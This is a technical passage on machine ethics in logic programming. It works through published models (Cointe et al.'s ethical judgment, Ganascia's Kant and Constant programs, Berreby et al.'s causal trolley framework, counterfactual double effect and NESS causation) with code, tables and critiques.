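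The condition `not poor(A)` treats an agent as able to give unless the program can show that the agent is poor. This makes no difference for Robin Hood, because the program contains `-poor(robin)`. But if the program contained nothing about Marian's money, it would conclude that she can give, whereas `-poor(A)` would require proof that she is not poor. An observer using `not poor(A)` might therefore blame Marian for not giving money she doesn't have.

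The agent then tests each action against six ethical principles. The 2016 paper gives the code for only one, `perfAct`, the perfect act. The project report *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) describes the other five in a few words each. The table follows Robin Hood's order of preference, and every definition in it except the one for `perfAct` is a reconstruction.

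| Principle | The action must be possible and also |
|---|---|
| `perfAct` | desirable, not undesirable, moral and not immoral |
| `dutNR` | moral, not immoral and not desirable |
| `desNR` | desirable and not immoral |
| `dutFst` | moral and not immoral |
| `nR` | neither undesirable nor immoral |
| `desFst` | desirable |

Boissier and colleagues describe `desFst` as covering possible actions that are "not undesirable", but all eleven actions in the paper's results would meet that description, and only three satisfy the principle. They describe the actions under `dutNR` as "undesired". This must mean that the agent has no desire for them, not that it wants to avoid them, because giving to Paul satisfies both `dutNR` and `nR`. With the definitions above, we get all 66 entries of the original table, which combines eleven actions with six principles. It is shown here with identical rows merged:

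| Action | `perfAct` | `dutNR` | `desNR` | `dutFst` | `nR` | `desFst` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| give to Paul | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| give to Little John, Marian, Prince John or Peter | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| steal from Little John or Marian | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| steal from Prince John or Peter | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| court Marian | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
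| wait | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

The final judgment takes two rules, here without the agent's name:

```
outranked(P) :- prefer(Q,P), satisfies(Q,Y).
right(X)     :- satisfies(P,X), not outranked(P).
```

The program finds the most preferred principle that at least one action satisfies and returns all the actions that satisfy it. No action is perfect, and only giving to Paul satisfies `dutNR`, so this is the rightful action. It is moral and possible, but Robin Hood does not desire it. The household robot's rule for `do` could not have selected this action, because that rule required every action to be desirable.

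The principles can also permit an action that is normally wrong. Suppose the orphan's only options are to steal the apple or go hungry. Stealing is desirable but immoral, and going hungry is undesirable, so `desFst` is the only principle that either action satisfies. He may therefore steal the apple under the reconstructed definitions. If a shopkeeper offers him an apple, accepting it satisfies a more preferred principle, and stealing is no longer right.

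Sometimes the program returns several actions. If Paul were neither poor nor rich, no action would satisfy `dutNR`, and the rightful actions would be stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian. These three actions satisfy exactly the same principles, so Robin Hood could not choose between them by reordering the principles. Cointe and colleagues call the principles naive and in need of more precise definitions.

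For simplicity, the model also covers only single, immediate actions. This can cause problems if an agent applies it repeatedly, as the Robin Hood program shows. In that program, giving makes the recipient rich and the giver poor. After giving to Paul, Robin Hood has nothing left to give and now wants to rob him. Since Paul is no longer poor, robbing him is not immoral. If the program ran again in this state, taking the money back would be one of its rightful actions. Evaluating whole plans, as in the suitcase example, would let a designer forbid giving money and then taking it back.

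### The murderer at the door

A fugitive hides in a friend's house. A murderer comes to the door, asks where the fugitive is and threatens to kill the host unless he cooperates. Immanuel Kant and Benjamin Constant argued about whether a person in this position may lie. In Cointe and colleagues' version, the host can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. He has moral rules to prevent murders and not to lie, and he wants to avoid trouble with the murderer.

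The host knows three principles. Under P1, he should do whatever is possible and has at least one moral rule or desire in its favour. Under P2, he should avoid whatever a moral rule forbids. P3 is the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms that a person foresees but does not intend. The paper gives these results:

| Action | P3 | P2 | P1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tell the truth | yes | no | yes |
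| lie | no | no | yes |
| refuse to answer | yes | yes | yes |

The host prefers P3 to P2 and P2 to P1. Cointe and colleagues compare the actions lexicographically, so a less preferred principle matters only when actions are equal under the more preferred ones. P3 excludes the lie. Telling the truth and refusing are equal under P3, so the host compares them under P2, which only refusing satisfies. He should therefore refuse to answer.

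The Robin Hood program's judgment rules give a different result. They stop at P3, the most preferred principle that any action satisfies, and return both actions that satisfy it. An agent that chose between them at random might betray the fugitive. The two methods agree about Robin Hood only because a single action satisfies `dutNR`.

In the survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) reports that many implementers of machine ethics test their systems with dilemmas and count a system as successful if it resolves one in a particular way. He found no agreement on how to validate such systems objectively. The murderer-at-the-door example shows that even a test with an expected answer is useful only if someone runs it on the code as well as working it out on paper.

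A designer can get the lexicographic comparison with weak constraints:

```
1 { do(A) : possible(A) } 1.
:~ do(A), not satisfies(p3,A). [1@3]
:~ do(A), not satisfies(p2,A). [1@2]
:~ do(A), not satisfies(p1,A). [1@1]
```

Lying has a penalty at level 3, and telling the truth has one at level 2. Refusing has none, so the solver selects it. For Robin Hood, the same method with six levels again selects the gift to Paul.

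In the French version, Cointe and colleagues describe the judgment as lexicographic and print a revised rule. In the notation used here, it becomes:

```
outranked(P,X) :- satisfies(P,X), prefer(Q,P),
                  satisfies(Q,Y), not satisfies(P,Y).
right(X)       :- satisfies(P,X), not outranked(P,X).
```

Under the new condition, `not satisfies(P,Y)`, an action Y that satisfies a better principle counts against X only if Y fails the principle P. The new rule does not break ties, and it approves actions that the older rule excluded. In the murderer case, all three actions satisfy P1, so none can outrank another, and the program approves them all, including the lie. The rule would also approve all eleven actions in Robin Hood's table, because they all satisfy `nR`.

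The French version also changes the case. The host now knows that he will die in the fugitive's place if he refuses, and he has only two principles. The first, which he prefers, requires that some moral rule or desire favour the action. The second forbids breaking any moral rule. All three actions satisfy the first principle, but only refusing satisfies the second, so the text again selects refusal, although the printed rule again returns all three actions.

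### Three ethical systems and one lie

Ganascia (2007) had already applied answer set programming to this case in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*. He wrote a separate program for each of three ethical systems. His speaker must answer the murderer's question, either truthfully or with a lie.

In the program based on Aristotle, an agent should choose the least unjust action, comparing actions by their worst consequences. If the designer states only that lying and murder are both bad, the agent tells the truth in half of the answer sets and lies in the other half. Adding the statement that a lie is better than a murder removes the answer sets in which the agent tells the truth. Ganascia objects that nothing in the system justifies this statement, so the designer has to supply it.

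Kant wanted to avoid depending on such a ranking. He required that a person act only on a maxim, or personal rule of conduct, that everyone could adopt. The program expresses this by extending the speaker's maxim to everyone and asking whether anyone could still be trusted. With `i` for the speaker, a simplified version is:

```
maxim(P,lie) :- person(P), maxim(i,lie).
untrusted(P) :- maxim(P,lie).
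trusted(P)   :- person(P), not untrusted(P).
ideal_world  :- trusted(P).
:- not ideal_world.
```

If the speaker claims a right to lie, so does everyone else. Then nobody is trustworthy, and the constraint discards the answer set, so the speaker has to tell the truth and give his friend away. The program can still represent a person who lies. If Peter alone has the maxim of lying, the speaker cannot trust Peter but can trust others. (Ganascia's printed code has `not trust(P)` where this version has `trusted(P)`. That condition would require a world with somebody untrustworthy in it, which contradicts his explanation.)

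Constant thought that general principles have more specific exceptions, and that nobody owes the truth to a person who does not deserve it. Simplified, his rules are:

```
say(truth)  :- not undeserving.
say(lie)    :- undeserving.
undeserving :- worst_result(truth,C), worse(C,lie).
```

The worst result of telling the murderer the truth is a murder, which is worse than a lie, so the murderer does not deserve the truth. Every answer set now contains the lie. Ganascia points out that the designer did not have to state that lying is better than giving someone away.

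The program gets its comparison from Ganascia's default rules for bad actions, which treat a bad action as worse than any other action unless the program establishes that it is better. Murder and lying therefore each count as worse than the other. In the Aristotelian program these two judgments balance, so its answer sets are evenly divided. Constant's rule checks only whether the result of telling the truth is worse than a lie, not the reverse, so the preference for lying comes from the form of the rule.

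| Program | What the speaker does |
|---|---|
| Aristotle, lies and murder unranked | tells the truth in half of the answer sets, lies in the others |
| Aristotle, with lies ranked above murder | lies |
| Kant | tells the truth |
| Constant | lies |

Cointe and colleagues object that programs of this kind judge an action by a single principle and treat the theory of the good as a mere parameter. In their own model, an agent can hold several principles at once and rank them. This makes agents easier to compare, but their host can avoid both telling the truth and lying because the model gives him a third option, refusing, and not because he can rank several principles. If we delete the row for refusing from their table, telling the truth satisfies P3 and lying does not, so the host betrays his friend, as in Ganascia's program for Kant.

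### Actions that are both moral and immoral

Lying to the murderer obeys the rule to prevent murders but breaks the rule against lying. In the Robin Hood program, two such rules would produce both `moral` and `-moral` for the same action, so the program would have no answer set. The same would happen if Robin Hood found an action both desirable and undesirable. The condition `not -moral` in `perfAct` does not help, because it is already true in any answer set that contains `moral` for the action.

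In the French version, Cointe and colleagues avoid this by recording "moral" and "immoral" as separate valuations, so an action can have both. Their example is an agent that trades shares and has environmental values. Trading shares in a producer of nuclear energy supports the fight against climate change but goes against promoting renewable energy. Both aims belong to the value "environment", so the trade is both moral and immoral, and the agent needs its ethical principles to reach a verdict.

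They tested such agents in a simulated market with four shares. Fifty agents placed random orders to keep prices moving, ten traded only for profit, and ten used the ethical judgment process. The ethical agents decided which trades were desirable by the same price signals as the profit seekers. The results add up ten simulations of thirty minutes each:

| Share | What the agent's morals imply | Share of trades |
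|---|---|---|
| Legrand | moral, because of a label | 49% |
| Accor | nothing | 28% |
| AB Science | nothing | 23% |
| EDF | moral and immoral, because of nuclear energy | 0% |

Only a profitable trade in Legrand satisfied the principle of the perfect act. The agents traded Accor and AB Science when nothing more ethical was available. They never traded EDF, because the principles as printed exclude any immoral action.

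The experiment confirms that the agents follow their settings, not that an environmentalist should avoid nuclear energy. One objection was enough to exclude EDF, just as a moment's pain was enough to keep the patient from the dentist. Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not represent degrees. In the French version, they add that they have not tried uncertain consequences and that the model should reason about causes.

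Boissier and colleagues outline a different model that weighs considerations against each other. Each belief, plan, desire, norm and value is an argument that can attack or support others. Supporters strengthen an argument, and attackers weaken it. Norms can attack plans but not desires, on the ground that the law should not dictate what anyone wants.

In their example, an agent monitors a patient who endangers his health by eating sweets and asks the agent not to tell his physician. The agent wants the physician to know and has an obligation to inform her. It values honesty, which rules out promising secrecy and then telling her. It also values privacy, but only as long as the patient is not endangering his health. The scores that Boissier and colleagues compute are:

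| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Inform the physician? | −0.09 | −0.98 |
| Promise to keep the secret? | −1.37 | −0.42 |

Informing the physician and making no promise have the better scores. The scores also let a designer see how far apart the options are, which the yes-or-no tests for Robin Hood could not show. But they depend on how many arguments the designer writes down, because each additional supporting argument strengthens an option even if it repeats an earlier point.

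### Judging Little John

An agent can also apply the judgment process to other agents. It works out which actions would be right and checks whether the other agent's action is among them. If the judge lacks some of the other agent's knowledge, it uses its own instead. Cointe and colleagues distinguish several cases:

| Judgment | What the judge takes from the other agent |
|---|---|
| blind | only the observed action |
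| partly informed about the situation | beliefs, desires and action descriptions |
| partly informed about the good | value supports, moral rules and action descriptions |
| partly informed about the right | principles and their order |
| fully informed | all of these |

Suppose Little John gives money to Peter. In a blind judgment, Robin Hood compares this with his own rightful action, giving to Paul, and finds Little John unethical. He then learns that Little John believes Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When he repeats the judgment with these beliefs, he finds the gift ethical.

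| | Robin Hood's beliefs | Little John's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Who is poor? | Paul | Peter |
| Action that satisfies `dutNR` | give to Paul | give to Peter |
| Verdict on the gift to Peter | unethical | ethical |

Robin Hood applies the same moral rules and principles both times. If the program had stored only a list of approved actions, such as "give to Paul", he could not have told whether Little John had different morals or different information. He would not have known whether to argue with Little John about generosity or tell him who was poor.

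An agent that adopts another agent's beliefs when judging it will excuse every honest mistake, however careless. If Little John could have seen Peter's fine clothes, Robin Hood might still want to blame him for not looking. The model has no rule for this, but a designer could add one that requires an agent to check certain facts before acting.

The other kinds of judgment also have uses. A patient can judge a physician by the medical code of ethics without being bound by it. An agent that knows another's principles can predict how the other would judge an action. A fully informed judgment tests whether conduct conforms to an ethics that the agent has publicly declared, such as an investment fund's promise to avoid certain industries. Passing this test requires only consistency, so a thief whose moral rules class theft as good could pass it.

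The printed rules for blind judgment are cruder than these definitions. With names shortened, they are:

```
ethical(J,B)   :- right(J,X,C), did(B,X,C), J != B.
unethical(J,B) :- agent(J), did(B,X,C), J != B, not ethical(J,B).
```

Here J judges B, and `right(J,X,C)` means that doing X to C is right for J. The verdict applies to the agent, not the action. If Little John gives to Paul and also robs a beggar, the gift makes him ethical, and the robbery does not change the verdict. Anything other than the judge's own best action counts as unethical, so Little John would be judged unethical for waiting, even though waiting harms nobody.

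The rules also use the judge's own abilities. If Robin Hood were poor, he could not give, so giving to Paul would not be among his rightful actions. He would then condemn Little John for giving to Paul, even though he would have done the same if he had money. A designer can avoid this by having the judge consider the other agent's abilities, even when everything else about that agent is unknown. She can correct the other problems by attaching each verdict to an action and adding a middle category for actions that are acceptable but not the best.

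### Trust and learning

A single action is weak evidence about an agent. In a 2017 talk, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l’éthique*, extend the model to everything that an agent does over a period of time. The judge divides these actions into those that conform to its ethics and those that do not, gives each a weight and computes an "ethical image" of the other agent:

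```
image = weight of the conforming actions / weight of all the actions
```

Suppose Little John makes three gifts that Robin Hood approves of, each with a weight of 1, and commits one robbery with a weight of 3. His image is 3/6, or 0.5, because the robbery now counts as much as the three gifts together. The judge then converts the number into a category. It can also compute a separate "moral image" for a particular set of moral rules, and might find Little John generous but dishonest.

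The agent can use the image to decide whom to trust. Since granting trust is an action, the agent can have moral rules about it. A forgiving agent might trust others despite a few lapses, while a strict one might not. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* uses this kind of trust to decide how agents cooperate.

In simulations with one market and six assets, Cointe and colleagues found that the images converged to values consistent with the agents' assigned ethics. This is encouraging, but the simulated agents had fixed ethics and full information about the market. An agent that behaved well only until others trusted it would be harder to judge, because its earlier good behavior would keep its image high for some time after it changed.

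*Approche multi-agent combinant raisonnement et apprentissage pour un comportement éthique* (2021), also co-authored by Boissier, combines rule-based judgment with machine learning. Judging agents with explicit rules evaluate the behaviour of learning agents, which use the verdicts as feedback. Several judges can assess the same learner from different moral points of view, which gives it richer feedback. In a simulated smart grid, the learners came to comply with the judges' rules when distributing energy, and they adapted when the rules changed.

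This arrangement lets non-programmers read and revise the moral rules without changing the learning method. But only the judges contain the rules. A learner that has stopped taking more than its share of energy has acquired a habit that fits the rules, and its behaviour alone does not show whether it would follow them in a situation the judges have never assessed.

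## Moral theories that need causes and intentions

In the Robin Hood program, a moral rule is based on the kind of action and the people involved. Taxing Paul is immoral because he is poor, whatever happens afterwards. In many moral theories, the judgement also depends on what the action causes, and in some it depends on whether the agent intended any harm.

The trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, shows why causes and intentions matter. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can throw a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In another version there is no side track, but the bystander can stop the trolley by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet many people accept throwing the switch and reject pushing the man.

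A list of forbidden acts cannot express this view. Listing "kill" forbids both acts, while listing "push" also forbids pushing someone out of the trolley's path. A common explanation of the difference is that hitting the heavy man is the means of saving the five, while hitting the person on the side track is a side effect. To apply this explanation, a program needs to represent how the events are connected.

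Sarmiento and colleagues describe two shortcuts that programs take instead. Some make the death an immediate effect of pulling the lever, which treats pulling the lever as equivalent to shooting someone. Others compare the world before and after the action and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots someone on the track before the trolley changes course, these programs attribute that death to the agent at the switch.

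### Four models

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, avoid both shortcuts by dividing the judgment among four models:

| Model | Question | Output |
|---|---|---|
| action model | What happens if the agent does this? | the events and fluents at each time |
| causal model | Which events led to which? | causal links |
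| model of the good | Which events are good or bad, and how much? | values with weights |
| model of the right | May the agent do it? | a verdict under each moral theory |

The action model and the causal model contain no ethics. A consequentialist theory, which judges actions by their outcomes, needs all four models. A deontological theory, which judges actions by duties and prohibitions, does not need the model of the good unless it also takes outcomes into account.

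The action model uses the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986 to reason about what happens over time. Like an action language, it describes how events change fluents. Slightly simplified, its core is:

```
holds(S,F,0)   :- sim(S), initially(F).
holds(S,F,T+1) :- occurs(S,E,T), starts(E,F).
holds(S,F,T+1) :- holds(S,F,T), time(T), not clipped(S,F,T).
clipped(S,F,T) :- occurs(S,E,T), ends(E,F).
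```

As in the suitcase program, fluents persist by inertia, here until an event ends (or "clips") them. S stands for a simulation. The agent gives each possible action its own simulation, so it can try them all on the same starting situation and compare the results.

An action occurs if the agent performs it and its preconditions hold. Berreby and colleagues add automatic events, which occur as soon as their preconditions hold, without anyone deciding on them. For example, a train on a clear stretch of track rolls on to the next stretch. The designer can also give some events priority over others, so that a train that hits someone does not roll on at the same moment.

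### A trolley case, step by step

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia's extended French version, *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, combines both trolley options in one situation. A train is rolling towards five people. The agent can divert it to a side track with two people on it, or push one person off a bridge into its path. The paper puts two people on the side track instead of the usual one so that different moral theories would give more varied results.

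The action model produces these events:

| Time | If the agent throws the switch | If the agent pushes the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the train moves to the side track | the person lands on the main track |
| 1 | the train rolls on | the train rolls on |
| 2 | the train rolls on | the train hits the person and stops |
| 3 | the train hits the two people | |

The causal model then links the events. An event causes a fluent if it makes the fluent true, and a fluent causes an automatic event if the fluent is one of that event's preconditions. These links form chains. For example, throwing the switch puts the train on the side track, where it rolls until it hits the two people, so throwing the switch causes that crash.

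The five people survive because a crash does not happen, so the model also needs a definition of prevention. Event E prevents another event if three conditions hold:

- E removes one of the other event's preconditions, directly or through a chain of events.
- At some later time, all the other preconditions hold.
- The other event does not occur from then on.

Under the middle condition, an action does not count as preventing an accident that could not have happened anyway. Both actions prevent the crash into the five people by this definition. Throwing the switch does so by taking the train off the main track, while pushing the person does so only through the crash that kills him.

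Berreby and colleagues use a right to life as their model of the good. Each fatal crash is bad, with a weight equal to the number of people it kills, and preventing a bad event counts as good. Throwing the switch therefore scores 5 − 2 = 3, and pushing scores 5 − 1 = 4.

The model of the right can now apply a consequentialist rule and a deontological one. In simplified form, with `imp` for "impermissible", they are:

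```
imp(act_utilitarianism,A) :- weight(A,N), weight(B,M), N < M.
imp(ban_on_killing,A)     :- causes(S,A,E), fatal(E).
```

Act utilitarianism requires the action with the best overall consequences, so it rules out throwing the switch and permits pushing. The ban on killing rules out both. Applying the ban doesn't require the scores, but it does require the causal model, because each action's immediate effect is only to move a train or a person.

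The ban leaves the agent with no permissible action, and the program does not evaluate standing by and letting the five die. Berreby and colleagues mention an extension that also records the actions an agent decides against.

Because the models are separate, a designer can replace one and keep the others. The 2017 paper shows this with a doctor who has three experimental treatments for a disease. For every 100 patients, the results are:

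| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Thirty of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the patients it kills. If the model of the good contains only the value of helpfulness, cures count in favour and deaths against. Gamma scores 20, Beta 5 and Alpha −5, so act utilitarianism permits only Gamma. If the model instead contains a right to life, the paper's rules count every survivor as a good outcome, including patients who are still ill. The scores become 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma, so the same rule permits only Alpha. In the French version, Berreby and colleagues no longer count an event as good just because it leaves a right intact.

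Separate models also save time. In the French version's examples, running the models one after another was 8 to 14 times faster than running all the rules as one program, because the solver could use each model's conclusions to limit the work for the next.

### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, covers actions with both a good and a bad effect. It permits such an action under four conditions:

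1. The action itself is good or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

Berreby and colleagues merge conditions 2 and 3, because they consider using an event as a means equivalent to intending it. A simplified program that also covers the trolley case is:

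```
imp(double_effect,A) :- bad(A).
imp(double_effect,A) :- causes(S,A,H), bad(H), causes(S,H,G), good(G).
imp(double_effect,A) :- causes(S,A,H), bad(H), prevents(S,H,G), bad(G).
imp(double_effect,A) :- weight(A,N), N < 0.
```

The top line expresses condition 1. The bottom line expresses condition 4, that the good consequences must at least balance the bad ones. The lines between them rule out any action that causes a harm that leads to something good or prevents something bad. The 2017 rules lack the line about prevention, but the trolley case needs it because the model of the good contains no good events in that case, only bad ones that do not happen.

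Pushing the person causes a bad event, the crash that kills him, and this crash prevents the crash into the five. The program therefore forbids pushing. The crash on the side track prevents nothing bad, and throwing the switch has a positive score, so the program permits it. With a cost-benefit test that permits every action with a score of at least zero, we have four theories that all disagree about the same events:

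| Theory | Throw the switch | Push the person |
|---|---|---|
| cost-benefit test | permitted | permitted |
| act utilitarianism | forbidden | permitted |
| ban on killing | forbidden | forbidden |
| double effect | permitted | forbidden |

In the medical case, the doctrine forbids Gamma whether the good is modelled as helpfulness or as the right to life, because the deaths supply the organs for some of the cures. It permits Beta under both models. Alpha fails condition 4 under the helpfulness model, since it kills more people than it cures, but passes under the right-to-life model.

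Because of condition 1, the choice of immediate effects matters. If a designer took a shortcut and made the two deaths an immediate effect of throwing the switch, the action itself would be bad, and the program would forbid it.

### What counts as intended

An early trolley program by Pereira and Saptawijaya has a constraint against intentional killing and rules that state which actions involve it. Berreby and colleagues object that the programmer makes the moral judgment by writing these rules, and has to make it again for every new case. Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, confirm that the program's definition of intentional killing depends on rules specific to each case.

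Another option is for the designer to state the aim of each action. Berreby and colleagues do this for Kant's principle that one must never treat people merely as a means, but always also as an end. Simplified, their rule is:

```
imp(kant,A) :- causes(S,A,E), involves(E,X), not aim(A,E).
```

An action is impermissible if it causes an event that involves people and is not the action's aim. Their double-effect rules, by contrast, do not use aims at all. They infer the intention from the causal chain. Four cases show where each method goes wrong:

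| Case | Expected verdict | Stated aim | Causal chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor gives a harmless drug that cures some patients and leaves others ill. | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| A man shoots his enemy for the sake of killing him. | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| A bystander diverts a trolley from five people to one, whose organs then happen to save a patient. | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
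| A bystander diverts a trolley from five people in order to kill his enemy on the side track. | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

The Kantian rule forbids the harmless drug because leaving patients ill involves them but is not the doctor's aim. It permits the shooting because the enemy's death is the aim. The rule wrongly equates treating a person as an end with aiming at some effect on that person. It also cannot distinguish between the two trolley options, since both involve people in a fatal crash that is not the aim.

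Judging by the causal chain gives the wrong verdict in the organ case because a harm led to something good, although the bystander did not need the harm to do so. It also fails in the enemy case, because the events are the same whether the bystander wants to save the five or take revenge. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that their framework handles intentions only implicitly, and they plan to add the agent's desires.

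A designer could combine the two methods:

```
intended(A,H)     :- aim(A,H).
intended(A,H)     :- aim(A,G), leads_to(A,H), leads_to(H,G).
imp(bad_intent,A) :- intended(A,H), bad(H).
```

Here a rescue counts as an event, and whatever stops or diverts the trolley leads to it. The agent intends its goal and every event that leads to it, but not the side effects, just as the dentist's patient wanted the filling but not the pain. Together with the test that weighs harms against benefits, these rules give the expected verdict in all four cases and still forbid pushing the man off the bridge. But they depend on correct information about goals, and while an agent can look up its own, it usually has to guess those of others.

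The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the events. In the trolley program, one crash both kills the person and stops the train. If the designer splits it into a collision, which stops the train, and a death, which follows from the collision, the death becomes the only bad event. Because the death does not help to save anyone, both the double-effect program and the combined rules then permit pushing. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Someone who pushes the man could claim to have intended only for his body to stop the train. To block this defence, the designer would have to classify the collision as bad.

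### Would the five have survived anyway?

In *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira use a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, to determine whether a harm was a means or a side effect. Suppose an agent acts to achieve a goal, and the action also causes a harm. If the agent would not have achieved the goal without the harm, the harm was a means, and the doctrine of double effect forbids the action. Otherwise, the harm was a side effect.

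They compare two trolley cases. In one, the side track is straight, and diverting the trolley is enough to save the five. In the other, the side track loops back towards the five, who survive only because the trolley hits a heavy man on the loop and stops. Their program for both, slightly adapted, is:

```
on_side_track(X) :- divert(X).
hit(X,Y)         :- on_side_track(X), standing_there(Y).

saved_from(X) :- track(straight), on_side_track(X).
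saved_from(X) :- track(loop), hit(X,Y), heavy(Y).

track(straight) :- foggy.
track(loop)     :- not foggy.

foggy.  standing_there(man).  heavy(man).
```

The fog hides part of the side track, so the agent believes the track is straight. The program uses abduction, and the assumptions it can make are the agent's possible actions. The goal is `saved_from(trolley)`, and assuming `divert(trolley)` achieves it.

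To test the harm, the system keeps this action, makes `hit(trolley,man)` false and computes the consequences again. With a straight track, `saved_from(trolley)` still follows from the rule for straight tracks. When the fog lifts and the agent removes `foggy` from its beliefs, only the rule for loops applies. That rule requires `hit(trolley,man)`, so `saved_from(trolley)` no longer follows.

| What the agent believes | Are the five safe if the trolley does not hit the man? | The harm is | Diverting is |
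|---|---|---|---|
| the track is straight | yes | a side effect | permitted |
| the track loops | no | a means | forbidden |

The test depends on what the agent knew. Someone who diverted the trolley in the fog acted permissibly, even though the man's body in fact saved the five. Saptawijaya and Pereira also let the agent defend itself afterwards with a more complex counterfactual: if it had known about the loop, would the five have survived without the diversion? They would not, so the agent can argue that leaving the trolley alone would have been no better.

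Most philosophers think that diverting the trolley is permissible even if the track loops, which counts against the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine of triple effect addresses this problem by distinguishing between acting in order that a harm occurs and acting because it will occur. In the loop case, the bystander diverts the trolley because it will hit the man already on the track, which the doctrine of triple effect permits. If the loop is empty and the bystander has to push a man onto it, both doctrines forbid the rescue.

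The counterfactual test has trouble when something else would also have produced the good outcome. In another of Saptawijaya and Pereira's examples, the man on the loop is too light to stop the trolley, so the agent pushes a heavy cart onto the track without knowing that a heavy man is inside. They report that the five would have died if the trolley had not hit the heavy man. Their printed program gives a different answer because it also includes the fact that the cart is heavy enough to stop the trolley. The five therefore survive whether or not the trolley hits the heavy man, and the test classifies the harm to him as a side effect.

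That seems a fair verdict on an agent who did not know about the man, but the same feature can excuse someone who kills deliberately. Suppose a bystander pushes two heavy men off a bridge together, and either of them could have stopped the trolley alone. If the trolley had missed one, the other would still have stopped it, so the test counts each death, taken separately, as a side effect. It therefore permits using two victims where it would forbid using one. The causal rules of Berreby and colleagues avoid this mistake if the trolley hits both men at the same moment, because the rules treat each collision as removing the trolley from the track.

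### Causes with a backup

Lawyers have the same difficulty with the but-for test, which counts an act as the cause of an injury only if the injury would not have happened without it. Sarmiento and colleagues use their pollution example to show this. A village gets its drinking water from a plant that fails when pollution in a lake upstream is too high. One of the two factories on the lake makes speakers, and the other makes life-saving medicines. The medicine factory normally cleans its waste water, but its own treatment plant is out of order. Either factory's discharge alone is enough to cut off the village's water.

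When both factories start production at the same time, the village loses its water, and would have done so even if either one had stayed closed. Under the but-for test, neither factory caused the loss. The result is the same if the speaker factory starts first and the medicine factory a few hours later, even though the speaker factory alone had already done the damage.

Sarmiento and colleagues instead formalise the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been sufficient.

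In the example, either of two sets is sufficient for a harmful discharge. One contains only waste water from the speaker factory. The other contains waste water from the medicine factory and the breakdown of its treatment plant. If both factories start together, both sets are complete, so both factories and the breakdown are causes.

Sarmiento and colleagues handle the case with a delay by counting only an event's actual effects, meaning the fluents it changes. By the time the medicine factory's waste water reaches the lake, the pollution is already too high. The discharge does not change that fluent, so the causal chain from the medicine factory ends there.

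| Who starts production? | But-for test | NESS test |
|---|---|---|
| both at the same time | neither is a cause | both are causes |
| the speaker factory first | neither is a cause | only the speaker factory is a cause |

The answer set program traces such chains backwards. Without the time steps, its main rules are:

```
ness(E,F)   :- direct_ness(E,F).
ness(E,F)   :- actual(E,U), ness(U,F).
actual(E,U) :- ness(E,C), trigger(U,C).
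```

An event E is a cause of a fluent F if it contributed directly to making F true, or if it helped to trigger another event U that is a cause of F. The program traces the village's missing water back to the failure of the drinking-water plant, then to the discharge, and then to the factories that started production.

Sarmiento and colleagues prove that this program is sound, meaning that every causal link it derives satisfies their definition, and complete, meaning that it derives every link that does. They give separate theorems for direct causes of a condition, causes through a chain, and causes of an event. The theorems require each condition to be written as a list of alternatives without redundant or contradictory parts. Like the framework, they assume that time moves in steps and that each event's outcome is certain. The proof rules out mistakes in translating the definition into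 the program, so anyone who disagrees with a result must disagree with the definition or the description of the case.

The definition deliberately leaves out blame. In another example, inspired by Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, a man is strapped to electrodes in a circuit with three parallel switches, any of which can complete it. One person closes a switch. A moment later, another closes a second switch just as someone else turns on the power. Sarmiento and colleagues considered whether to count only the first switch as a cause, along with the power. They decided that both switches were causes, since both were closed when the current began to flow, and that the order might matter only for responsibility. In the same way, the two factories can be equal causes of the water shortage even if we blame the maker of speakers more than the maker of medicines.

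Sarmiento and colleagues leave prevention to future work, which limits how useful their definition is for the trolley problem. If the trolley hits two heavy men at once, both collisions rightly count as causes of the trolley stopping. But the five people on the track were alive at the start and stayed alive, so the definition makes the initial state, not the collisions, the cause of their survival. A double-effect rule for this case therefore needs a separate definition of prevention, such as that of Berreby and colleagues.

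## Choosing when wants, duties and abilities conflict

A moral theory may permit several actions or none, but the agent still has to act. The agent may want one thing, have a duty to do another and be unable to do both. Its designer then has to decide which takes priority.

### Selfish and social agents

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) gives an agent separate rules for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires (BOID). Its intentions are commitments from earlier decisions. Its beliefs include what it can or can't do, such as "I can't get time off work".

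Broersen and colleagues list fifteen kinds of conflict, because any combination of the four components can produce one and a component can also conflict with itself. A man who should visit his mother-in-law but thinks he has no time has a conflict between an obligation and a belief. If he wants to smoke in an office where smoking is forbidden, his desire conflicts with an obligation.

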